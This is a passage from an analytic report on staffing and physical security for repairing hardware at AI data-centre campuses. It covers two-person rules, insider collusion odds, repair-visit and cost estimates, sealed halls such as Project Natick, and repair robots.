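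The workload would also be heavier than at Microsoft. Insight Global's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China. If the total was 500, each escort averaged ten a month, not counting work with engineers elsewhere. Technicians in a minimum team of 16, working in pairs on 39 one-hour visits a day, would average almost 150 visits each per month. Microsoft's escorts struggled even though these sessions were much less frequent, which suggests that skill was a larger problem than fatigue, though both could matter at a rack.

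An operator can test whether observers are paying attention by staging harmless violations, such as having a technician add an unauthorised part that a later inspection will remove. If one visit in 100 included a test, a 100,000-GPU cluster would have one about every 2.6 days and would reach 29 tests in about 74 days. If observers caught all 29, the operator could be 95% confident that they detect at least 90% of violations of that kind. The result would not apply to subtler tampering, and it would be too optimistic if staff learned to recognise the tests.

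Closer observation does not help if the observer is colluding with the person being watched. In *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, Bruce Schneier compares the NSA's rule with the earlier case of John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer who sold encryption secrets. Walker's spy ring included a friend, his brother and his son, so an adversary may not have to recruit each person separately. Operators should avoid pairing relatives or close friends, although they will not know about every relationship.

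If an escort isn't qualified to recognise a harmful repair, an adversary needs to recruit only the technician. The escort then adds little protection against subtle tampering.

Schneier, in *Protecting Against Leakers*, notes that two-person control can double personnel costs and argues that the best defence is to have fewer trusted people. If each technician independently had a 1% chance of working for an adversary, a team of 100 would have a 26% chance of including at least two such people, compared with 1.1% for a team of 16. In practice, the chances are not independent, because an adversary that recruits one technician may try to recruit that person's colleagues.

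A smaller team has a disadvantage if two members are already conspiring. If each of the 39 daily visits gets a new random pair, two conspirators would work together about once every three days on a team of 16 technicians, compared with about once every 127 days on a team of 100. Each technician on a smaller team also makes more visits. An operator with a small team would therefore depend more on rack cameras and reviews by people outside the team, and would gain more from reducing the number of visits.

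## A staffing estimate for 400,000 accelerators

A campus of 400,000 accelerators would need about 170 employees to repair its hardware in pairs around the clock, with a plausible range of 75 to 370. The two-person rule and the security checks at the door account for about 100 of the 170.

At least one campus of this size already exists. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had the computing power of 1,019,000 H100s in November 2026, supplied by newer Nvidia B200 and B300 GPUs. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* counts 58,300 B300s at a Meta site as equal to 147,000 H100s, or about 2.5 each. If the same ratio holds for Abilene's mix of chips, the site has about 404,000 GPUs.

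### From failures to rack visits

At eight GPUs per server, 400,000 GPUs fill 50,000 servers. Some of the inputs below come from operators' records, some are inferred from related figures, and others are assumptions that a site manager should replace with local data.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 1,000 server-days | 2.3 | 3.8 | 6.4 | Low and middle measured, high inferred |
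| Hands-on share | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Inferred |
| Visits per server repair | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | Assumed |
| Link failures a day | 15 | 32 | 70 | Measured rates, scaled to 800,000 links |
| Visits per link failure | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | Assumed |
| Hours at the rack | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Assumed |
| Hours for security checks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Assumed |
| People per visit | 2 | 2 | 2 | Two-person rule applied at each rack |

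The three failure rates give 115, 190 and 320 failures a day. In the middle case, the number of visits is:

- servers: 190 × 0.4 × 1.25 = 95
- network links: 32 × 1.9 = 61
- counted twice: 95 × 8.4% = 8
- total: 95 + 61 − 8 = 148 visits a day

The subtraction avoids double counting, because some link failures stop a training job and so already appear in the server figure. The middle and high cases use 8.4%, the share of interruptions caused by switches and cables in Meta's Llama 3 job. The low case uses 5.3%, the share from Meta's later job. The overlap is uncertain, but even doubling it would remove only eight more visits a day from the middle case.

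The total leaves out most visits for worn memory and slow servers that never interrupt a job. Every ten such visits a day would require about 11 more employees.

### From visits to employees

The average number of visits under way at any moment is

visits per day × hours per visit ÷ 24

For example, 200 visits a day of 1.5 hours each would mean an average of 12.5 visits in progress at once, with 25 people on the floor if everyone works in pairs. Filling one post around the clock takes about 4.7 employees, because a year has 8,760 hours and someone on a 40-hour week works about 1,860 of them after holidays, sickness and training. The 25 posts would therefore need about 118 employees, before any allowance for idle time or busy periods. By the same calculation, the middle case of 148 visits a day would need about 87.

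Security checks make each visit longer. Suppose people pass through the mantrap at the Red Zone entrance one at a time, taking two minutes each, so a pair spends four minutes entering and four leaving. If an inspector also spends ten minutes checking tools and parts in each direction, the checks add 28 minutes, or roughly half an hour. That raises the middle case from 87 employees to 116. A pair that stays inside for several jobs would save most of the mantrap time, but someone would still have to check each new part.

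Failures also arrive unevenly. The middle case averages 12.3 visits under way at once, but if failures are random and independent, the campus needs 18 pairs to start every job immediately 95% of the time. The pairs would be busy for 69% of their shifts, leaving the rest for breaks, training and paperwork. Real failures cluster more than random ones, so even 18 pairs would sometimes fall behind.

| | Low | Middle | High |
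|---|---|---|---|
| Failures a day | 115 | 190 | 320 |
| Server visits a day | 29 | 95 | 240 |
| Link visits a day | 29 | 61 | 133 |
| Visits counted twice | −2 | −8 | −20 |
| **Rack visits a day** | **56** | **148** | **353** |
| Average visits under way | 4.7 | 12.3 | 29.4 |
| Employees for the average load | 44 | 116 | 277 |
| Pairs needed for busy periods | 8 | 18 | 39 |
| **Employees, including busy periods** | **75** | **169** | **367** |

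These totals exclude the inspectors at the door. In the middle case, inspectors would spend about 49 hours a day checking tools and parts, which is the work of ten employees. If the campus has eight buildings and each always has an inspector on duty, it would need 38 inspectors.

### Escorts, and one pair for a whole hall

The number of cleared employees depends on who does the repairs and how the operator interprets the two-person rule. This table uses the middle case. "Cleared" means holding SenL-5, the draft standard's highest vetting level.

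| Arrangement | Cleared employees | Outside technicians |
|---|---|---|
| One technician, no security rules | 0 | 66 in total, from any employer |
| Two cleared technicians at each rack | 169 | 0 |
| Outside technician with one cleared escort | 85 | 85 |
| Outside technician with two cleared escorts | 169 | 85 |
| One cleared pair in each of eight buildings | 75 | 0 |

Using outside technicians with a single escort halves the number of people who need the highest clearance, but does not reduce the number who can touch the equipment. With two escorts, the number who can touch the equipment rises by half.

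The last row assumes that two cleared people only have to be somewhere in the same building, so they can work on separate jobs. According to Oracle (2025), the Abilene campus has eight buildings, so one pair in each would fill 16 posts. An average of 1.5 visits would be under way per building, so the pairs could just about keep up. Under a standard queueing formula, jobs would wait about three hours. A bigger practical problem is that one technician would be alone whenever the other took a break outside the hall. A third person per building would solve that and raise the total to 113 employees.

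Assigning each technician to one building would limit their access, but it would require more staff because pairs from quieter buildings could no longer help in a building with many failures. To start 95% of jobs immediately, each building would need four pairs of its own. The campus would then need 32 pairs instead of 18, or about 300 employees instead of 169. An operator could compromise by assigning technicians to groups of two or three buildings.

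### Staff at existing AI campuses

No operator appears to publish how many hardware technicians work at a large AI campus. Companies do release total job numbers, but many are promises made before the site opened.

The best staffing figure comes from Fairwater, a Microsoft campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that nearly 550 full-time employees supported the first building, and expected about 800 once a second opens. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* puts the first building's capacity at 446,000 H100-equivalents and projects that the second will double it. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per GPU, the first building has about 177,000 GPUs.

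| Campus | Jobs | Accelerators | Jobs per 1,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater, first building | 550 on site | 177,000 | 3.1 |
| Fairwater, two buildings | 800 expected | 353,000 | 2.3 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Over 1,000 announced | Nearly 500,000 | About 2 |
| Abilene and nearby expansion | 1,700 expected | At least 404,000 | Up to 4.2 |

The New Carlisle figures, from Blackridge Research's *AWS Project Rainier*, cover the first phase of a campus that Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI reports that Oracle's 1,700 jobs at Abilene include those at a nearby expansion that OpenAI later dropped, so the number for the original campus is probably lower.

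At two to four jobs per 1,000 accelerators, a campus of 400,000 would have 800 to 1,700 staff. The middle estimate of 169 would be 10% to 21% of that total, which seems plausible because most of the staff do other work. Microsoft (2025) lists security contractors, building maintenance, and mechanical and electrical engineers among the operations jobs in Wisconsin, along with IT operations. Its earlier projection of about 500 jobs also counted contractors, so the figure of 550 probably does too.

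AI campuses need many more people than ordinary data centres. Microsoft says one of its data centres typically supports around 50 full-time roles. *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) gives a range of dozens to a few hundred for large sites, including more than 300 planned at a Meta campus in El Paso. The high estimate of 367 repair staff would exceed the whole workforce at many of these sites.

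Job promises can also change a great deal. The first commitment for Abilene was at least 57 employees, according to Gizmodo. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that the developer, Crusoe, expected more than 100. Both figures are below the middle estimate for repair staff alone. Oracle's later figure is 30 times the original commitment.

The closest thing to a count of technicians is a set of job adverts. DatacenterDynamics found at least 35 open technician positions at Abilene, plus several for night technicians, while the campus was under construction. Thirty-five technicians could staff only seven posts around the clock, far too few for the middle case if they were meant to cover the whole campus. If they were meant for the first of eight buildings, the same staffing in every building would come to 280 technicians. The adverts don't show which is closer, and Oracle may already have filled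 other positions.

### The cost of slower repairs

Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the Abilene site at $31.2 billion. Over an assumed life of five years, that comes to $6.2 billion a year, or about $43 a day per accelerator and $340 a day for eight.

In the middle case, technicians repair 76 servers a day. If each repair took a day longer, 76 more servers would be out of service at any time. They would make up 0.15% of the campus and cost

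76 × $340 × 365 = $9.4 million a year

The same delay would cost about $3 million a year in the low case and about $24 million in the high case. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion for a cluster of a million GPUs, calculating that the effect on performance would stay below 1% even if manual work delayed replacements by several days.

The half-hour of security checks takes up very little computing time. Across 95 server visits a day, it keeps about two extra servers out of service, at a cost of about $250,000 a year. The extra staff cost more. Gizmodo gives an average wage of $57,600 for the jobs first promised at Abilene. If employing someone costs twice their wage, the 103 extra employees that the security rules require would cost about $12 million a year, or 0.2% of the yearly cost of the hardware. People with the highest clearance would probably earn more than the average.

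Because delays cost so little, an operator should probably let some repairs wait. Cutting the middle case from 18 pairs to 14 would save 38 employees, or about $4.3 million a year. By the same queueing formula, the average job would wait about 40 minutes, and the lost computing time would cost only $0.3 million. But the remaining pairs would be busy for 88% of their shifts, which leaves little time for breaks and could make observers less attentive.

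All of this assumes that a spare server takes over while the broken one waits. If a single job used the whole campus and stopped, the idle hardware would cost about $710,000 an hour. Salpekar and colleagues found that when a job had no servers on standby, finding a replacement could take up to five minutes. Stopping the whole campus for five minutes would cost about $59,000, as much as leaving one server broken for almost six months.

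### Which inputs matter most

The table below changes one input of the middle case at a time. The ratio of busy to idle time stays the same except in the row that varies it.

| Input | Range | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per visit, including checks | 1 to 3 | 85 to 254 |
| People per visit | 1 to 3 | 85 to 254 |
| Link visits a day | 29 to 133 | 132 to 251 |
| Failures per 1,000 server-days | 2.3 to 6.4 | 130 to 237 |
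| Hands-on share | 0.2 to 0.6 | 119 to 219 |
| Share of shift spent on visits | 88% to 50% | 132 to 232 |
| Visits per server repair | 1.1 to 1.4 | 157 to 181 |

The length of a visit and the number of people at the rack affect the estimate most, partly because their ranges are wide and partly because they apply to every visit. A 10% change in either changes the number of employees by 10%. A 10% change in the server failure rate or the hands-on share changes it by only about 6%, because links account for the rest of the visits.

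The number of people per visit is a policy choice, so the most important unknown is how long a visit takes. It is also one of the easiest to measure, because an operator can time a few hundred ordinary repairs. The average may well be lower than assumed here, since reseating a transceiver should take much less time than replacing a compute tray. If link visits took half an hour at the rack instead of 1.5 hours, the middle estimate would fall from 169 employees to 134.

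Better failure records would still help because they are the only way to tell whether a site is closer to 56 visits a day or 353. The staffing estimate differs almost fivefold between those two figures.

### Costs that grow with visits, people and equipment

Repair labour and checks on tools and parts are proportional to the number of visits, so halving the visits halves this work. The number of employees falls more slowly, because a smaller team has a harder time absorbing busy periods. It also cannot fall below one pair per building unless buildings share pairs. The low case is already at that minimum, with eight pairs for the eight buildings at Abilene, so reducing visits further would not save any more staff.

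Vetting grows with the number of employees, regardless of how many repairs each one does. For 169 employees, the company would have to do 156 repeat screenings a year on the draft standard's schedule and 338 on RAND's. If 20% of the technicians left each year, the company would also have to vet 34 replacements.

Vetting could easily take longer than training. Oracle (2026) plans a paid 12-week course, with no college degree required, for data-centre technicians at another Stargate campus, in New Mexico. A company could train a large group of recruits in three months, but each would need an escort until their clearance came through, which would add to the work of the cleared staff.

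A larger team is also more likely to include insiders. If we again use a placeholder of 1% for the chance that any one technician works for an adversary, the chance that the team includes at least two such people is 17% with 75 employees, 50% with 169 and 88% with 367. Hiring extra pairs to shorten the repair queue therefore makes collusion more likely, while saving very little computing time.

The number of routine inspections grows with the amount of equipment, so they continue even if nothing breaks. RAND's weekly inspections would cover 794 racks a day on a campus of this size, more than five times the number of repair visits in the middle case. If a pair of inspectors spent 15 minutes on each rack, the inspections would require another 78 employees.

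### What changes with 72 GPUs in a rack

The estimate uses servers with eight GPUs because most of the failure records come from them. Newer campuses use denser machines. Fairwater's racks each hold 72 GPUs, according to CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says*.

In Nvidia's NVL72 design, 400,000 GPUs would fill about 5,556 racks, with 100,000 compute trays of four GPUs each. Each tray is a server, so the number of servers doubles from 50,000 to 100,000. Applying the rate of 3.8 failures per 1,000 server-days to trays would give 380 failures a day instead of 190, but that estimate would be too high if most failures come from the GPUs, whose number has not changed.

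The Llama 3 record gives a rough upper limit. GPUs caused 64% of the interruptions. If all the other causes doubled with the number of servers, the campus would have

190 × (0.64 + 2 × 0.36) = 258 failures a day

The true increase should be smaller, because the other causes include software bugs and network faults. At 258 failures a day, the middle estimate would rise from 169 employees to 205.

Repairs would also take longer, since technicians have to drain coolant and use a lift. If the average server visit took two hours at the rack instead of 1.5, the middle estimate would be 194 employees at the original failure rate and 239 at the higher one. These figures assume two people per visit, although a tray that takes two people to move may require a third to watch.

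The rack's own switches add failures that the older records do not include. The campus would have 50,000 NVLink switch trays, and no public failure rate is available for them. For every failure per 10,000 tray-days, the campus would need five more repairs a day and about seven more employees.

A broken compute tray takes four GPUs out of service instead of eight, so delaying every server repair by a day would cost about half as much, or $4.7 million a year at the original failure rate. But a switch-tray repair can take all 72 GPUs in the rack out of service, which costs about $3,100 a day. An operator that let most repairs wait would therefore still want a pair available for switch trays.

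## Reducing visits with spare servers, sealed halls and robots

The staffing estimate assumes that technicians respond to failures around the clock. An operator could instead delay repairs to broken servers, keep people out of a hall for months or years, or use robots for some of the repairs.

### Training that continues without the broken server

A broken server can stay in its rack only if the job has a replacement. In Meta's tests, a cold restart returned all the job's GPUs to the company's internal cloud and requested a new set. A warm restart used a few GPUs that the job had kept in reserve. Warm spares greatly shortened the search for a replacement, but Salpekar and colleagues found that other parts of the restart took longer on larger clusters. Opening the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000.

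Their solution is to divide the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, groups of thousands of GPUs that each hold a full copy of the model. Training and recovery then work as follows:

1. Each replica trains on its own share of the data. A step takes about 20 seconds.
2. The replicas exchange gradients, the numbers that determine how to adjust the weights, and all apply the same update.
3. If a server fails, the other replicas wait for a 60-second timeout, drop the affected replica and carry on.
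4. The affected replica takes in a spare server, restarts and copies the current weights from a healthy replica.
5. While it is copying, it contributes a gradient of zero. It then applies the same update as the others, so all the copies match again.

In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the pause after a failure from ten minutes to three. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that with a failure every 18 minutes, effective training time, the share of the day spent training, would rise from 44% to 80%. The three-minute pauses alone would leave 83%, and losing one of 12 replicas for another seven minutes after each failure would account for the difference. The 18-minute interval is disputed. With a failure every 50 minutes, as the 32,000-GPU job's record implies, the shorter pause would raise effective training time from 80% to about 94%.

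Dropping and restoring replicas changes how much data the model sees in each step. In tests on 256 GPUs, this made training more variable but had no significant effect on the final model. This result is less certain to hold for a months-long run on 98,000 GPUs.

This method makes spare servers more important, because without a spare, one broken server could keep a replica of 8,192 GPUs, or 8% of the cluster, out of the job. The spare also has to take the failed server's place in the network. A compute tray in another rack cannot fully replace a failed tray in an NVL72 rack, because the NVLink cables do not leave the rack.

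Waiting can also make the repair more secure. If the broken server still responds, staff can erase its drives remotely before anyone opens it. NIST's rule on clearing storage before a technician without security clearance starts work is much easier to follow when the server has been idle for days.

### A weekly repair day

Suppose 200 servers a day need hands-on repair in a fleet of 50,000. This is slightly above the high estimate for 400,000 accelerators, which is 192 a day. If technicians enter only once a week, and each repair takes a team 1.5 hours:

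- servers waiting by the end of the week: 200 × 7 = 1,400, or 2.8% of the fleet
- servers waiting on average: 1,400 ÷ 2 = 700, or 1.4%
- teams needed to repair them all in 24 hours: 1,400 × 1.5 ÷ 24 = 87.5, or 88 in practice

The number of days on which people enter falls from 365 a year to 52. Technicians still make 1,400 repairs a week, so there are as many parts to check and as many opportunities to tamper as before.

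At $340 a day for each idle server, the delay would cost $87 million a year. At the middle estimate of 76 repairs a day, it would cost $33 million, almost three times the $12 million that the security rules add to staff costs at that rate. A weekly repair day is an expensive security measure, although it would use only 0.5% of the fleet's capacity at the middle estimate.

It also requires far more people than continuous repair, which needs about 13 teams at a time, or at least 118 employees. Running 88 two-person teams on each of three eight-hour shifts would take 528 people, all of them vetted if the site uses only its own cleared staff. The operator would have to find other work for most of them on the remaining six days.

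A rotating schedule avoids this problem. If the operator divides the campus into seven sections and opens one each day, 200 repairs will be waiting in that day's section, and 13 teams can complete them in 24 hours.

| Schedule | Days a year each section is open | Average servers waiting | Peak servers waiting | Teams at once | Cost of idle servers a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous repair | 365 | Few | Few | 13 | Small |
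| Whole campus once a week | 52 | 700 | 1,400 | 88 | $87 million |
| One section a day | 52 | 700 | 800 | 13 | $87 million |
| Whole campus every four weeks | 13 | 2,800 | 5,600 | 350 | $347 million |

Rotation also reduces the number of spares needed, because the sections peak on different days. The disadvantage is that the same technicians would work in every section. An operator that wanted to limit each technician to one building would need more staff.

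The main security benefit comes on the days when a section is closed, because motion detectors can treat any movement as an intrusion. With continuous repair, an alarm system has to distinguish intruders from authorized technicians. Inspectors can also search a section at the end of its repair day, before it closes for six days.

Emergencies could reduce that benefit. A coolant leak can't wait a week, and a broken switch tray may idle 72 GPUs. If only 2% of the 200 daily repairs were urgent, technicians would make four emergency entries a day across the campus. Each section would then be entered on about 43% of the days it was meant to stay closed.

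If one in five repairs fails and the server has to wait for the next repair day, the average delay would grow by 1.75 days, and the number of servers waiting would rise from 700 to 1,050, or 2.1% of the fleet. An operator could avoid some of this delay by running post-repair tests quickly enough to retry failed repairs on the same day.

### Microsoft's underwater data centre

A sealed hall takes batching much further, with years between openings. The best-known trial is Microsoft's Project Natick, which put a data centre on the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands in June 2018. According to Microsoft, the steel vessel was about the size of a shipping container, held 864 servers in 12 racks and was filled with dry nitrogen at normal air pressure. The company designed it to run for up to five years without maintenance and raised it in July 2020.

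DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* gives failure counts for the vessel and for a control group in an ordinary data centre. It counts 855 servers underwater, nine fewer than Microsoft. Over 25 months and eight days, or 769 days, the results were:

| | Servers | Failures | Share that failed | Failures per 1,000 server-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater | 855 | 6 | 0.7% | 0.009 |
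| On land | 135 | 8 | 5.9% | 0.077 |

The underwater servers failed about one-eighth as often. There were only 14 failures in total, so from chance alone, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 30 times lower.

The reason for the improvement is uncertain. Microsoft suggested in 2020 that the main causes were the nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and the absence of people bumping into components. The steady temperature may also have helped. The trial changed all three conditions at once, so the failure counts can't show how much each contributed. Microsoft sent failed servers and air samples for analysis but was still studying the possible reasons six years later, according to *AI’s land problem is pushing data centers into the ocean* (Kshetri, 2026).

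If people cause a large share of failures, fewer visits would mean fewer faults to repair. If the nitrogen matters more than keeping people out, a sealed hall on land would have to be filled with it, and technicians would need breathing equipment to enter. That would deter casual entry but make emergencies and two-person supervision harder to manage.

Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that Natick had ended. Noelle Walsh, who headed its data-centre operations, told DCD that the project "worked" but that she was not building underwater data centres anywhere. Microsoft gave no reason. Kshetri cites outside analyses that point to environmental permits and the need to upgrade equipment faster. Experts interviewed for ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* thought Natick had never been a feasible option for businesses.

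Others have continued to develop underwater data centres. Kshetri describes a $226 million one in Shanghai that began full commercial operation in May 2026. Repair remains a major obstacle because operators may have to raise an entire sealed module to fix one computer.

### What would happen to GPUs in a sealed hall

Even on land, Natick's servers were much more reliable than GPU servers. IBM's A100 servers averaged 0.66 crashes per 1,000 server-days, almost nine times the rate of Natick's control group on land. An eightfold improvement would only bring IBM's rate down to about that of the control group.

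Microsoft's plan for a hall without staff was to switch off the few servers that failed and replace them all after about five years. The table below applies that plan to GPU servers, using the earlier estimates of hands-on repairs. If failures are independent and every server is equally reliable, the share lost after *t* days is

1 − e^(−rate × *t* ÷ 1,000)

| Case | Hands-on repairs per 1,000 server-days | Lost after one year | Lost after one year, failures cut eightfold | Lost after five years, failures cut eightfold |
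|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.46 | 15% | 2% | 10% |
| Middle | 1.5 | 42% | 7% | 29% |
| High | 3.8 | 75% | 16% | 58% |

These loss estimates are probably too high, because some servers fail repeatedly while others rarely do. A server that would have needed five repairs in a year counts as only one loss if nobody repairs it. But even in the low case, the hardware would have to be much more reliable before an operator could leave a GPU hall closed for years.

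Sealing may reduce failures less in GPU clusters than it did in Natick. Memory faults were the largest cause of interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, and it is not obvious that clean nitrogen or keeping people out would stop memory stacks from wearing out. Sealing is more likely to help network links, because dirt, vibration and technicians' movements disturb them.

Power use differs greatly too. Natick's servers used 240 kilowatts in total, while Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* puts a campus in Ohio at 471 megawatts of power for computing and 536,000 H100-equivalents. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per B300 GPU, that is about 2.2 kilowatts per GPU, so Natick's power supply could run about 109 B300s, or one and a half NVL72 racks. Natick's results are weak evidence of how reliably pumps, hoses and coolant would work for years in a hall with thousands of such racks.

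### RAND's design for running finished models

A sealed hall is easier to justify for inference, or running a trained model, because many copies of the model can work separately and a broken server stops only the copy that uses it. In the middle case, with no gain in reliability, a hall that opened every three months would lose about 13% of its servers before each opening. It would lose more capacity if each copy needed a full rack, since one failed tray could stop all 72 GPUs.

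RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes buildings designed from the start to run trained models at SL5. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. It uses formal methods to prove mathematically that the most important components and the protocols linking the parts meet their specifications.

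The design also keeps features to a minimum. RAND accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and says these constraints limit how widely operators could use such buildings. It recommends the buildings for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It considers the technology ready and urges companies and governments to start detailed design and prototyping.

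In the talk *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (March 2026) started from the losses that a secure AI data centre must prevent, then removed every step and feature it did not need. Their design has minimal staff on site, tight limits on what enters, fixed software with no networking, and a service that can tolerate delays and interruptions. That tolerance makes minimal staffing practical, because nobody has to rush in when something breaks. They also argued that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

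Training fits these constraints poorly because engineers change the code often, as ByteDance's many deliberate restarts show, and a synchronous job needs a replacement for each server it loses. A company could still train its models in a hall with regular repairs and move the finished weights to a sealed one. That would protect the weights during use, which may last much longer than training, but technicians could still reach the training servers.

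### Microsoft's repair robots and the five levels of automation

Robots could reduce human visits without leaving hardware broken. Microsoft researchers built prototype robots for the first two of the five steps in the company's link repairs, reseating and cleaning transceivers.

One prototype is an arm with a narrow gripper. Cameras guide the gripper between the cables, where it gently pushes them aside and grasps the transceiver's pull tab without putting pressure on the fibre. The other is a cleaning unit that separates the cable from the transceiver, photographs and cleans both, checks the result and puts them back together. The whole operation takes a few minutes. Hong and colleagues reported in 2024 that the unit inspected eight fibre ends in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person. If the unit can't verify that a part is clean, it requests human help.

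They defined five levels of automation, adapted from those for self-driving cars:

| Level | How repairs happen |
|---|---|
| 0 | Technicians do everything by hand |
| 1 | Technicians operate automated devices |
| 2 | Robots do specialised tasks under supervision or by remote control |
| 3 | Robots complete whole tasks with limited supervision |
| 4 | Robots do every repair without supervision |

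Hong and colleagues placed their work between Levels 2 and 3 and judged that a fully self-maintaining data centre was "many years away". The hardest problems were crowded cables and the variety of parts, such as the dozens of transceiver designs in a large data centre. They recommended standardising the parts that robots have to grip. They also doubted that humanoid robots would suit most of the work, since dense racks are hard to work in even with human hands.

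The two prototypes could remove many link visits. If each repair step again cures half of the faults that reach it, the first two steps account for 1.5 of the 1.94 visits per fault. In the middle case for 400,000 accelerators, with 32 link failures a day, the remaining human visits would be

32 × (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625) = 14 a day

instead of 61. Total rack visits would fall by about a third, from 148 a day to 101. A robot that could also replace the transceiver would reduce link visits to six a day. These figures assume that the robots never need help. If they asked for it on 10% of their jobs, technicians would make about five more visits a day.

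Better connectors could prevent some of the same visits. According to the trade publication Capacity, Microsoft's Azure data centres will use a type of 3M fibre connector that should need less frequent cleaning and inspection.

### Robots at work in 2025 and 2026

Meta has the most detailed public record of recent trials. Since June 2025, it has tested two dual-armed Watney robots on cabling work at its campus in Altoona, Iowa. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, says the robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision. That puts them at about Level 2. Meta is also testing a Kinova arm that switches servers off and on, and ABB machines that reseat components at the Prometheus campus in Ohio.

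Meta's robots in regular use do simpler jobs. tbreak, a technology news site, describes one that moves heavy racks and another that tracks inventory. Meta is testing the inventory robot for failure inspections, but its camera can't distinguish red indicator lights from green ones, so people still do some checks. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* also describes a finger-like device that presses the power buttons of machines such as Mac minis. Operators can already restart most GPU servers remotely, so a button-pressing robot would save few visits in a training cluster.

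A Meta worker told WIRED that a successful cable-swapping robot could eliminate up to 80% of the workload in some roles. This is one person's forecast for jobs that are mostly cabling. In the middle case, network links account for only about 40% of rack visits.

Other companies' robots mostly work around the racks. RoboticsTomorrow's *Data Centers Are Expanding* (2026) reports that Amazon uses robots to process used hardware and that Google had just begun deploying them in its data centres in 2024. Google is particularly interested in using them to move heavy GPU racks, according to DCD's *Google tests robots for managing data center hard drives and equipment*. Walsh told DCD that Microsoft was interested for a similar reason and still needed people. Microsoft's researchers have a broader goal, and the company now describes robots that would handle hardware from rack assembly to repair and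 disposal.

Exclaim Robotics, a Swiss start-up, is developing mobile robots to clean optics, reconnect cables and replace drives. The company has raised $4.95 million (Oladimeji, 2026) and says its robots will not require changes to the building.

None of these projects appears to automate the replacement of an NVL72 compute tray, which involves coolant, a lift and delicate connectors. In the middle case, the 87 daily visits that are not for network links would therefore remain largely manual, except for those that need only a reseat.

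Slow robots can still be useful, because repairing a broken link can wait if traffic has another path. How often a person has to finish the job matters more than speed, but published accounts of Meta's trials don't include a figure for this.

### New ways to attack a hall with robots

An attacker who took control of a repair robot could use its cameras and motors to photograph equipment, unplug cables or remove a drive without entering the building. This would give the attacker some of the access that two-person rules are meant to restrict. Hong and colleagues list security against such threats as an open research problem.

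The risk from a robot depends partly on what it can physically do. One with a gripper shaped only for transceivers can disrupt a network but would struggle to steal a drive, while a mobile robot that replaces drives can reach the parts most likely to hold checkpoints. An operator could limit robots to reseating and cleaning at first, and fit drive bays with locks that only people can open.

At Level 2, a remote engineer may steer the robot when it gets stuck. If the engineer works for the manufacturer, someone on site has to decide whether each movement is safe, and may not know enough to judge. Microsoft's digital escorts have the same weakness. It would be safer to limit the robot to a fixed list of actions, tie each job to a repair ticket and require two trained employees to approve anything outside the list.

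Mobile robots may also conflict with the draft SL5 standard's ban on wireless devices in Red Zones. A robot on a rail could use a wired connection, but one that roams between racks would have to work offline unless the operator got an exception to the ban. Robot software updates could also bring malicious code into the hall, so staff would have to screen them as they would server firmware.

Robots also break down. Suppose a campus of 5,556 NVL72 racks had one robot for every 20 racks, or 278 robots. If each needed service every 60 days, technicians would attend to almost five a day, far fewer than the 47 link visits a day that the robots could save. If each needed service every week, technicians would attend to about 40 a day, and most of the saving would disappear.

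If robots can drive to a repair bay inside the protected area but away from the racks, technicians can service them without reaching any servers. Inspectors would still need to search each robot before it left the bay, since it could carry a stolen drive out or a planted device back in. Technicians would still have to go to the servers if a robot broke down in the aisle or with its gripper inside a rack. This could be especially difficult at Level 4, because Hong and colleagues expect such halls to be built for density and energy efficiency instead of human access.
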